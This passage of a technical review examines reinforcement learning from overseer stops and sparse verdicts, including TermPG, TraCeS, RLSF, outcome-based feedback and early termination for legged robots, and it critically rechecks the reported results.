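Suppose the driver earns a reward of 1 per step, and an action that the passenger dislikes raises the chance of a stop by 0.1 at that step only. With 50 steps left, the action lowers the driver's reward by 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. With 5 steps left, it lowers it by 0.5. If the action also adds a bonus of 2, the driver should refuse it early in the ride and take it once fewer than 20 steps remain, even though the passenger dislikes it just as much at both times.

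If the passenger remembers the action, and the chance of a stop stays 0.1 higher for the rest of the ride, the early loss is much larger. With 50 steps left, the driver can expect to complete only about 9, a loss of about 41. With 5 steps left, the loss is still only 1.3, so the driver takes the bonus.

TermPG therefore doesn't need a designer to decide how much reward a unit of hidden cost is worth, because the reward the agent could still lose determines it. This is convenient, but it gives the passenger's preferences less weight as the ride nears its end. The effect mostly doesn't show in Backseat Driver, because the road never ends, so there is always more reward ahead.

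Tennenholtz and colleagues claim that avoiding stops and maximising reward are aligned. In the example, this is true with 50 steps left but false with 5. The claim also depends on the reward being positive. Rewards in the TerMDP lie between 0 and 1, so a longer ride never earns less than a shorter one. But designers often give an agent a negative reward for every step so that it finishes quickly. A driver who loses 1 unit of reward per minute on the way to a destination 40 minutes away would do best if the passenger got out immediately. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which an agent risks getting stuck in a state where it keeps losing reward. If the penalty for entering the unsafe end state is only 1, the best policy goes straight there. The safe route becomes better only when the penalty exceeds 2.

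Many simulated walking robots receive a constant "alive bonus" for every time step on which they haven't fallen over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed this bonus from its test tasks because otherwise the task reward would implicitly encode the safety objective. Whether maximising reward also favours survival therefore depends partly on how the designer writes the reward.

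Ending the episode at a stop can also make an agent too cautious. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated lander to stay close to its existing behaviour, its prior policy, and set the penalty for stops to zero. The lander should have kept that behaviour, but it learned to avoid stops because each one ended the episode, and its success rate collapsed. They concluded that ending the episode is enough to make a policy avoid stops above all else, and used truncation instead. The lander received no task reward, so it had less reason to finish its task than a driver who earns a fare. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn to avoid stops while doing its task badly.

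### Fixed penalties for being stopped

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed amount p from the reward whenever the passenger ends the ride. In the example where the dislike lasts for one step, this adds 0.1 × p to the expected loss, however much of the ride is left.

| Steps left | Expected loss, no penalty | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
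| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

With a penalty of 20, the driver refuses the bonus of 2 until the last step, where it makes no difference. The penalty protects the passenger late in the ride, but the designer has to choose its size.

Thomas and colleagues calculated how large a penalty must be if the agent is never to choose an unsafe action. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. They assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H* steps. The optimal agent then always prefers safe actions if

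C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. The required penalty grows with H* because discounting shrinks the penalty before it reaches the action that caused it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. For a delay of 10 steps, C must exceed 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 11 at the moment of the violation. For a delay of 38 steps, like the one between the hard braking and the passenger's exit in the taxi example, the single penalty must exceed 46. With γ = 0.9, it must exceed 538, so a short-sighted agent needs a far larger penalty.

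In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a sufficient finite penalty always exists in their setting, and that raising it further doesn't make the agent worse at the task. The designer could in theory choose a huge penalty, but they point out that this may lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

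Both proofs concern deterministic systems in which the agent can avoid failure altogether. They don't cover a passenger who sometimes leaves for no good reason, and when stops are partly random in this way, a larger penalty does reduce task performance. In the coin game, even a driver who never touches a coin has a 22% chance of being stopped within 100 decisions. No penalty can remove that risk, and each increase pushes the agent to give up more reward for a smaller reduction in it. With a penalty of 100, the driver in the table would turn down a bonus of 9 on the last step to avoid a 10% chance of a stop that would no longer lose it any fare.

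### Results with coins

Tennenholtz and colleagues compared TermPG with three policy-gradient (PG) baselines. Plain PG ignores stops. Recurrent PG has a memory of the ride so far, from which it could in principle work out the total cost. The third baseline adds a fixed penalty for each stop. They also tested TermPG with a fixed penalty and with a cost penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated total cost from the reward at every step. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs with different random seeds.

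| Test | Plain PG | Recurrent PG | PG, fixed penalty | TermPG | TermPG, fixed penalty | TermPG, cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 6.0 ± 0.8 |
| Human stops | 4.9 ± 1.5 | 5.0 ± 1.8 | 7.4 ± 1.7 | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 7.7 ± 0.3 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 ± 1.8 | 2.8 ± 0.1 | 7.6 ± 2.3 | 9.7 ± 1.1 | 11.8 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 1.4 |
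| Seaquest | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 1.0 |
| Breakout | 1.4 ± 2.8 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.0 | 8.2 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 1.0 | 2.3 ± 2.3 |
| Asterix | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |

These scores are total task reward, without the penalties. They don't count coins, stops or hidden costs, so they don't directly measure how well the agent satisfied the passenger. An agent could score 8.7 by driving for 87 steps with one car behind it and no coins, or for 29 steps with three cars behind it and several coins. A higher score suggests fewer or later stops, since a stop ends the reward, but it could also come from faster overtaking.

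With coins, TermPG scored 8.7, about 1.5 times the best baseline's 5.9. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that TermPG doubled the best baseline's reward, which doesn't match these figures. The difference between the two scores is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Recurrent PG did worse than plain PG, although its memory contained everything it needed to estimate the passenger's mood. Having the history doesn't seem to be enough if the agent still has to learn from rare stops which parts of it matter.

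### Results with human stops

In a second experiment, Tennenholtz and colleagues replaced the dislike of coins with data from people. They trained an agent in the game without stops, saved copies at various stages from beginner to expert, and recorded more than 5,000 rides driven by these copies. Five people watched randomly chosen recordings and ended a ride whenever the driving made them uncomfortable. The instructions were deliberately vague so that people could stop a ride for different reasons. This produced 512 examples of stops, many of them after the agent had switched back and forth between lanes for no apparent reason.

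A classifier was then trained to predict these stops, and fitted them best when given the last 35 decisions. It replaced the passenger while TermPG learned, so no person watched the learning agent. Because the classifier was trained on rides by earlier agents, it may be wrong about driving styles that none of them showed. An agent maximising reward could drift towards the styles that the classifier wrongly allows. This wouldn't show in the scores, because a ride that a real passenger would have ended counts as a success if the classifier lets it continue.

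TermPG scored 8.3 in this setting, compared with 7.4 for the baseline with a fixed penalty. With five runs each, the difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. TermPG with a cost penalty scored 11.8, a much clearer improvement, although the text describes the effect of adding penalties as small. The same variant scored only 6.0 with coins, barely above the best baseline. A designer who didn't already know what the passenger disliked would have had no obvious way to choose between the variants.

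People's stops also depend on how well they understand the agent. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, 160 participants decided when they would take over from a simulated car that drove badly only in the leftmost lane. Those who first watched a more informative selection of five rides made better choices. Some of the 512 stops may likewise reflect what the viewers expected the car to do next.

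### Results in four arcade games

MinAtar is a set of simplified Atari games. Tennenholtz and colleagues gave the overseer a hidden dislike in each of four of them. In Space Invaders, the overseer dislikes bullets that narrowly miss the agent's ship; in Seaquest, a submarine at medium depth; in Breakout, a paddle at the far left or right of the screen; and in Asterix, any position right next to an enemy. Each offence counts as 1, with b = 6 and a memory of 30 decisions, as in the coin game.

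The best version of TermPG beat the best baseline in every game. The margin was largest in Breakout, where plain TermPG scored 8.2 and the best baseline scored 1.4. Some of the percentage improvements that Tennenholtz and colleagues report don't match the scores in their table. They report 80% for Space Invaders, but the scores work out to 55%. Adding a penalty helped in some games and hurt in others, and they recommend tuning the penalty for each task.

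They chose these costs to represent dislikes that need not agree with the reward, but several of them discourage bad play. A paddle near the centre of the screen can reach the ball quickly, and an agent that keeps its distance from enemies is less likely to lose, so learning these dislikes also teaches the agent something about how to win. These games therefore test TermPG where avoiding stops is most likely to help the agent earn reward. A coin in the lane the agent needs for overtaking is a harder case, because the agent has to give something up to avoid it.

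### Which parts of TermPG matter

To find out what each component contributes, Tennenholtz and colleagues removed or changed one at a time. The table gives mean scores.

| Version | Coins | Human stops | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| No optimism | 7.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| No survival discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
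| Window half as long | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Window twice as long | 8.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

The version without optimism uses the average of the three cost networks instead of the lowest estimate. Its performance was much worse in Space Invaders and Breakout, unchanged in Asterix, and slightly better with human stops, where the score rose from 8.3 to 8.8. Tennenholtz and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss in performance as significant. Optimism helps an agent that would otherwise give up too early on actions it has hardly tried. It may matter less when ordinary exploration already produces enough examples of the disliked behaviour. Tennenholtz and colleagues also tried to encourage exploration more directly with a reward bonus for situations where the networks disagreed, but this mostly made the results worse.

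A designer won't usually know how long a passenger remembers an offence, so it is encouraging that using the wrong window did little harm. Doubling the window left the scores about the same or better in all six tests. Halving it lowered the scores by more than a point in both driving tests, perhaps because the shorter window left out coins or lane changes that had led to some of the stops.

Training TermPG took 67% longer on average than training plain PG on the same machine. Most of the benefit seems to come from the survival discount, since removing it lowered the score in every test. With human stops, TermPG without this discount scored 5.9, while the baseline with a fixed penalty scored 7.4.

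However, the two versions also differ in how far ahead they look. The version without the survival discount uses a fixed γ of 0.99, as do all the baselines, so it looks about 100 decisions ahead. Full TermPG uses only the survival discount, which is about 0.9975 while the passenger is content, so it looks about 400 decisions ahead. The scores count all rewards equally, however late they arrive, which favours the more far-sighted agent. Some of TermPG's advantage may therefore come from looking further ahead rather than from predicting stops. A baseline with a fixed discount of 0.9975 would separate the two effects.

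## Locating the steps that caused a rejection

In the driving game, the agent knows at which decision the passenger got out. Many overseers reveal less. A passenger might give a thumbs up or thumbs down only after the ride, or a safety team might watch recordings at the end of the week and mark each ride acceptable or unacceptable. If a 100-step ride is marked "unacceptable", the driver can't tell whether the problem was at step 22 or step 90. The driver also loses the evidence from steps where the passenger chose not to get out, which in the TerMDP provided much of the information about which actions were harmless.

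### What one signal per run can teach

The problem is easiest if the passenger gives each ride a numerical score that is the sum of hidden scores for its steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) treat every ride as an equation. Suppose a ride with three hard brakings and one sudden lane change scores −7, and a ride with one of each scores −3. The rides differ by two brakings and four points, so each braking lowers the score by 2 and each lane change lowers it by 1. Real scores are noisy, so the algorithm uses least squares to estimate the step scores from many rides. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of rides, as in TermCRL.

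A thumbs up or down carries less information than a score. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) models the chance of a thumbs up as a logistic function of a weighted sum of the ride's features. The agent tries to collect as many thumbs up as possible. Its regret again grows with the square root of the number of rides, but computing the policy for the next ride may be impractical without further assumptions.

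The best policy may also depend on the whole history of the ride, even when the features just add up. Suppose a risky shortcut raises or lowers the total by 2 with equal probability. If the total is 3, the shortcut lowers the chance of a thumbs up from 95% to 86%. If the total is −3, it raises the chance from 5% to 14%. A driver whose ride is going badly should therefore take the shortcut, like the TerMDP driver whose passenger was about to leave.

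### Asking for verdicts more often

The passenger could also give a verdict every quarter of an hour. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each run into m equal segments and ask how much the extra verdicts help. When each verdict is a thumbs up or down, their bound on regret contains the factor exp(H·r/2m), where H is the length of the run and r is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. With H = 100 and r = 0.1, the factor is 148 for one verdict per run, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size.

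The cause is the flat part of the logistic curve, as in the TerMDP. The total for a long run can lie far out on the curve, while the total for a short segment stays near the middle. If the passenger gives numerical scores instead, the curve does not apply, and Du and colleagues found that extra segments hardly help. Finer grades may therefore be an alternative to more frequent verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes sorting each run into one of several categories instead of two.

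Researchers who train language models can check only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or every step, which is called process supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcome labels needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Their theorem applies to learning from a fixed set of recorded runs, each with its total reward, and requires the runs to cover the relevant actions well.

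For good coverage, the theorem requires only that individual steps be common, even if every full sequence of steps is rare. Suppose a driver turns left or right at random at each of 20 junctions. Any particular route appears in about one ride in a million, but a left turn at any given junction appears in about half of the rides, and so does a right turn.

Learning from outcomes may be harder for an agent that has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this efficiently under fairly general conditions. It also presents a two-step problem in which an agent that sees the reward for each step learns quickly, while one that sees only the total needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper also shows that an agent that first fits a reward model to the outcomes and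 then explores with it can get permanently stuck gathering no useful data.

A polynomial difference can also be large in practice. For a chain of n steps in which every step matters, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the number of examples needed with outcome labels at about n/ln n times the number needed with step labels. That ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

An agent can learn about individual steps from verdicts only if the steps determine the verdicts. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a language model that writes out its thoughts about a solution and then predicts whether the outcome is right. If the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct, the model can predict it accurately only if its thoughts contain information about the steps. This fails when the model can predict the outcome without that information.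 For example, if a passenger rejects nearly every ride at night, a driver can predict the verdicts from the time of day and learn nothing about braking.

When a program gives the verdict, it is easy to check the agent's work more often. *ProCredit* (2026) trains language-model agents on tasks that change settings in applications, and reruns the acceptance checks after every turn. Two failed runs that would both have scored zero then receive different credit if they completed different parts of the task. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a separate model score each turn, adds these scores to the outcome reward, and reports that this helps on long tasks. A human overseer can't check this often, so the agent needs a way to work out how much credit each step should get from a single verdict.

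### Spreading a score or a verdict over the steps

Return decomposition locates the steps responsible for a numerical score. In *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a network predicts the final return after each step of a run, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. If the predictions after four steps are 8, 8, 3 and 3, the third step receives −5 and the second and fourth receive zero. The method redistributes the return without changing its total, so misplaced credit slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

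The network can easily assign credit to the wrong step because later states often reveal what happened earlier. If the passenger looks angry at step 99, the network can change its prediction there and assign no blame to the hard braking at step 22. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

Simpler methods assign rewards to steps without predicting the return at each one. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the total reward equally among the steps and relies on averages over many runs. The method in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) fits step rewards to the total using a random subset of the steps.

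Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) uses a method close to equal shares for accept-or-reject verdicts. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that every action in a given state is either safe or unsafe, and that the designer already knows the limit on the total cost. An evaluator watches a run, then rejects any segment that contains an unsafe action.

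The chance that the evaluator accepts a segment is then the product of the chances that each of its steps is safe. Fitting this product directly makes training unstable for long segments. For example, if a new network gives every step a 90% chance of being safe, it gives a 100-step segment only a 0.003% chance of being accepted. RLSF therefore copies the verdict on a segment to each of its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled steps.

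The classifier learns what share of the segments containing a step were accepted, and RLSF treats the step as unsafe if that share is below half. Suppose a quiet street leads to a dangerous crossing, and appears in 20 accepted segments and 30 rejected ones. Its share is 0.4, so RLSF marks the street as unsafe although nothing bad happens there. With enough data, RLSF's only errors are safe steps marked as unsafe. A policy that respects the limit under the inferred costs therefore respects it under the true ones, but it may give up reward to avoid safe steps. Chirra and colleagues expect shorter segments to reduce the problem, but only one-step segments are certain to remove it.

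### TraCeS: a product of per-step factors

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, keep the product and drop the assumption that the designer knows the limit. Their estimator gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, which is the estimated chance that the run is still acceptable after this step if it was acceptable before. The product of the factors is the chance that the whole run is acceptable:

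P(acceptable) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The negative logarithm of each factor becomes a surrogate cost, which is a per-step cost that stands in for the hidden one. Here is a run of three steps:

| Step | Factor | Chance that the run is still acceptable | Surrogate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Step 2 accounts for almost all of the total cost of 0.72. The TerMDP likelihood contains a similar product of survival probabilities, but the TerMDP agent observes when the stop occurred. Here the estimator receives only a verdict of 1 or 0 for the whole run, and training adjusts the factors so that their product predicts that verdict.

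The estimator relies heavily on accepted runs to locate the steps that caused a rejection. A hundred factors of 0.99 multiply to 0.37, so the estimator can predict that the overseer accepts a 100-step run only if it sets nearly every factor very close to 1. It needs only one low factor to predict a rejection. Its predictions are best when it gives low factors to steps that appear in rejected runs but not in accepted ones. The quiet street before the crossing also appears in 20 accepted segments, so giving it a low factor would make the predictions for those 20 segments worse.

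The estimator is a recurrent network, which compresses the run so far into a few numbers, so it can give a third lane change a lower factor than the first. To keep training stable, it adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying them, and caps each step's surrogate cost at 7. It outputs a range for each cost, and Low and colleagues ask for verdicts on the runs whose total cost is most uncertain relative to its size.

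The surrogate cost in TraCeS resembles the credit in RUDDER, but it measures the change in the prediction on a logarithmic scale, with the sign reversed. TraCeS uses this cost in a constraint, whereas RUDDER redistributes a reward, so RUDDER's guarantee about the best policy doesn't apply to TraCeS.

### From surrogate costs to a constraint

The designer chooses a target d for the share of acceptable runs, which Low and colleagues set to 0.9. The average of the estimated chances P over the policy's runs should then be at least 0.9. Standard methods for constrained Markov decision processes can't handle this directly because they need a cost that adds up over steps, and P is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and Jensen's inequality makes the step safe:

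log(average of P) ≥ average of log P

If the average of log P is at least log d, the average of P must be at least d. Reversing the signs gives an ordinary constraint:

average total surrogate cost ≤ −log d

For d = 0.9, the limit is 0.105. The constraint is stricter than the original target. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of run equally often, with P = 1.0 and P = 0.8. The average is exactly 0.9, so the policy meets the target. The two kinds of run have total costs of 0 and 0.223, which average 0.112, so the policy violates the constraint.

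The gap is small here, but it grows quickly when some runs are clearly bad. A run with P = 0.001 has a cost of 6.9. Even if all other runs are perfect, the constraint allows such a run only about 1.5% of the time, although the designer was prepared to accept 10%. Low and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap, but it becomes very loose for long runs because P can be extremely small.

The constraint is conservative only relative to the estimator's predictions. If the estimator wrongly classifies a driving style as acceptable, Jensen's inequality doesn't correct the error. In tasks without a natural end, TraCeS also discounts the surrogate costs, so later violations count for less and the argument from Jensen's inequality no longer holds for the whole run.

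PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy on the reward minus the surrogate cost multiplied by a penalty weight. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below, so the designer has to choose d but not the weight. Unlike the TerMDP driver, who cares less about the passenger as the end of the ride approaches, an agent with an undiscounted constraint has as much reason to avoid a violation at the last step as at the first. But once a run is almost certainly unacceptable, further violations hardly change P and the verdicts provide little information about them, so the agent has little reason to behave well for the rest of the run.

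### Results on twelve tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. In four, a walking or hopping robot earns reward for running fast but must stay under a speed limit. In another four, a robot or car must circle a central area without leaving its boundaries, and in the last four, robots run along an avenue between safety boundaries. Each step that breaks a task's limit has a hidden cost of 1, and a run is acceptable if its total cost is at most 25. The simulator gave the verdicts, checking the total so far every 20 steps, or every 5 in the avenue tasks.

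Of the comparison methods, PPO-Lagrangian is given the true costs and the limit, and RLSF is given the limit. Like TraCeS, the cost-threshold baseline (C-T) is given neither; it estimates a limit and a cost for each step. The table gives the average reward and then the average hidden cost, which should be at most 25. Its last column gives the number of labelled runs for RLSF, C-T and TraCeS, in that order. RLSF's software doesn't support the avenue tasks.

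| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | C-T | TraCeS | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 / 12,000 / 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 / 12,000 / 4,005 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 / 6,000 / 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 4,349 / 6,000 / 2,749 |
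| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 6,690 / 6,000 / 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 / 6,000 / 5,735 |
| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | – | 655 / 33.3 | 591 / 21.4 | – / 6,000 / 6,521 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | – | 569 / 13.3 | 568 / 23.3 | – / 6,000 / 8,832 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 in all 12 tasks, while C-T did so in five. Even PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in five tasks, because its Lagrange multiplier, the weight it puts on cost, tends to swing around the right value.

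TraCeS did less well on reward. In Walker2d, it had the lowest reward and the highest cost of the four methods. RLSF also had a higher reward and a lower cost than TraCeS in HalfCheetah, although it used more labelled runs in both tasks. In Ant and Walker2d, C-T stayed within the limit and earned more than TraCeS. The advantage of TraCeS is therefore that it reliably stays within the limit when nobody knows what the limit is. This was clearer when Low and colleagues allowed only 1,000 labelled runs. TraCeS still kept its cost below 25 in every task, while C-T exceeded 25 in ten. However, the reward of TraCeS in Walker2d fell from 2,211 to 1,657.

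The comparison with RLSF is not entirely fair to either method. RLSF had the advantage of knowing the limit, but it is designed for an evaluator who rejects a segment because it contains something unsafe. In these experiments, the verdicts were based on the running total instead. A harmless segment late in a run that had already exceeded the limit was therefore labelled bad, and an early segment with several offences was labelled good.

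The label counts also understate the overseer's work. A 1,000-step run with a verdict every 20 steps has 50 verdicts, so the 4,657 runs in Ant correspond to more than 230,000 verdicts. An overseer could save effort by finding only the first rejected checkpoint, since that determines all the later verdicts. The counts also leave out the recorded runs that Low and colleagues used to train the estimator beforehand. In a test on four tasks, TraCeS stayed below the limit without this earlier training but earned somewhat lower rewards.

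With 5,000 labelled runs and a single verdict at the end of each, the average cost was 16.6 in Ant and 6.2 in CarRun, but 26.6 in AntRun and 50.8 in HalfCheetah, so this strictest version of the problem remains only partly solved. Spacing the verdicts 100 steps apart instead of 20 pushed the cost above the limit in Hopper and Walker2d but improved the reward in Ant. The exponential benefit in the theory of Du and colleagues therefore didn't show up consistently.

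All these results are average costs, so they don't show whether 90% of the runs were acceptable, which the constraint was meant to ensure. In Walker2d, the average was 24.1 with a standard deviation of 3.9 across eight training runs, so some of the eight policies probably averaged more than 25.

In a small study, Low and colleagues replaced the simulator's verdicts with a person's. The annotator watched a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, and rejected any run in which it fell within 150 steps. They trained each method three times, with 100 labelled runs each time, and the annotator then judged ten new runs from each resulting policy without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs with TraCeS (67%), 15 with RLSF (50%) and 10 with C-T (33%). With so few runs, the lead over RLSF could easily be due to chance. The task reward was switched off,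 so the study did not measure how much reward an agent would give up for a person's approval.

### What the surrogate costs locate

Low and colleagues checked whether the blame falls on the right steps by comparing the surrogate costs with the simulator's hidden ones. Steps with no hidden cost received much less blame than the average step in the same run. Blame was above average in a five-step window around the point where the total crossed 25. The estimator had learned to assign blame from verdicts that were at least 5 steps apart, and usually 20.

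Steps before the crossing also contribute to a rejection. Suppose a passenger tolerates 25 hard brakings, each with the same hidden cost, and rejects the ride at the 26th. An ideal TraCeS estimator would give the first 25 a factor of 1, because the ride is still acceptable after each of them, and attribute the rejection entirely to the 26th. The policy can still learn to stop braking hard after the 25th time, because it also receives the estimator's summary of the ride. The agent has no reason to leave its allowance unused, which may explain why several average costs in the table are close to 25. But the surrogate costs would mislead a designer who wanted to know what the passenger dislikes.

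The verdicts often aren't enough to identify which step caused a rejection. Factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98 have the same product as 0.5, 0.99 and 0.98, so a single run fits both explanations. Other runs help only if they contain one of the two suspicious steps without the other. C-T has a similar problem, because adding the same amount to the limit and to the total cost leaves its predictions unchanged. Low and colleagues therefore describe their credits as surrogates useful for control, and don't claim to recover the true costs.

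### Overseers who change their minds

TraCeS assumes that a violation can't be undone. It estimates the chance that a run is acceptable as a product of factors no greater than 1, so the estimate can never rise during the run. This assumption fits a collision or a broken speed limit but may not fit a passenger's mood. In the TerMDP, by contrast, negative costs can cancel earlier offences, and the passenger in the driving game eventually forgets a coin.

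Suppose a passenger is annoyed at step 20 and would reject the ride there, but has calmed down by step 60 and would accept it. The correct estimates are 0 at step 20 and 1 at step 60. TraCeS can't produce these estimates because its estimate at step 60 can't be higher than at step 20. The best compromise is 0.5 at both steps, which doesn't help the driver predict either response.

If the passenger gives a verdict only at the end, the estimator can predict it correctly by keeping every factor before the last step close to 1 and basing the last factor on the whole ride. It would then attribute any rejection to the last step, and the driver would learn nothing about where the ride went wrong.

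Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran into this collapse in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, with language models that solve mathematics problems. Their network learns from verdicts on whole solutions and estimates after each step whether the solution so far contains an error. In an early version, the predicted verdict depended only on the highest of these estimates. The network soon predicted almost no risk of error until the final step, where the estimate rose sharply. They fixed this with a weighted average that gives higher estimates more weight but includes every step, so the early estimates keep receiving a training signal.

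They then tested whether the network could find the first wrong step in a solution without flagging any steps in correct solutions. Trained on 30,000 solutions with one verdict each, it scored 64.3 out of 100, close to the same network trained on labels for every step. The verdicts in this test came from people who had checked the reasoning. When Jia, Fang and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer instead, with different models and training data, the best average score was 40.2, against 38.1 for the next-best method. Final answers are less reliable because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. To measure the effect of this, they replaced a fifth of the correct solutions in the first test with flawed ones that still counted as correct. The score fell only to 62.0, so mislabelled solutions probably explain little of the difference between the two tests.

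## Legged robots trained with programmed terminations

The designer of a legged robot often knows its limits in advance. For example, the motors of Solo-12, a light four-legged research robot, should not apply more than 3 newton metres (Nm) of torque, and its knees should not hit the ground. In simulation, a program can check these limits at every step and end the episode, or reduce the reward, when the robot breaks one. There is no hidden cost to infer, so these experiments show how the frequency and severity of stops affect learning.

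### Ending the episode at the first violation

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns a constrained Markov decision process into an ordinary one. The episode ends as soon as the total cost exceeds the limit, and the agent receives a final reward r_e. With a limit of zero, any violation ends the episode.

Sun and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the best policy for the early-terminated process also solves the constrained one if r_e, the reward added at termination, is low enough. Suppose the best safe run earns 60, and a reckless run earns 80 before its first violation. The agent does best by being reckless if r_e is 0, but the safe run is better once r_e is below −20. If the reckless run earns only 30 before the violation, an r_e of 0 is low enough.

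The designer still has to choose r_e, which is the same problem as choosing a fixed penalty in the driving game. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, replaces the hand-tuned penalty with one based on the agent's estimate of future reward. Over five training runs of a humanoid learning to stand up, this penalty led to fewer failures and more consistent results.

Early termination saves the agent from exploring states it should never enter. If 40 of 100 states are forbidden and the agent can't leave them once inside, a bound from Sun and colleagues implies that an algorithm without early termination has at least 1.6 times the worst-case regret of one with it. They also trained three simulated robots to walk or hop. The robots didn't learn to move unless a fall ended the episode.

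The disadvantage is that an agent stopped repeatedly near the start sees little of the environment beyond it, a problem Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They added a recurrent network to help the agent apply what it has learned to unfamiliar states. In a maze with lava, their agent reached the goal in 10 of 10 runs on an easy map and 8 of 10 on a hard one. Without the recurrent network, the same learning algorithm succeeded in 2 of 10 runs on each map.

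### Cutting off unpromising runs

A stop can also speed up learning even when the agent has done nothing dangerous. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) end an episode, with no further reward, whenever the agent enters a state that an expert would rarely or never visit. A person can trigger these emergency stops, or a program can derive them from recordings of the expert.

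Ainsworth and colleagues split the agent's regret into two parts:

Regret ≤ number of episodes × [J(best policy) − J(best policy with stops)] + learning regret

Here J is the expected return of one episode. The first part is the reward the agent permanently gives up because the best route may lead through a forbidden state. The second part, the learning regret, is the reward it loses while learning, which falls because the agent has fewer states to explore. One standard bound on this regret includes a term proportional to the square of the number of states, so forbidding half of them cuts that term to a quarter.

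The permanent loss is small if the expert rarely visits the forbidden states. Let ξ be the sum of the probabilities that the expert visits each of them during an episode. With rewards of at most 1 per step and H steps, the best policy with stops earns at most ξH less than the expert. For ξ = 0.02 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 2 per episode. Because this loss recurs in every episode, Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using the stops early in training and then continuing without them.

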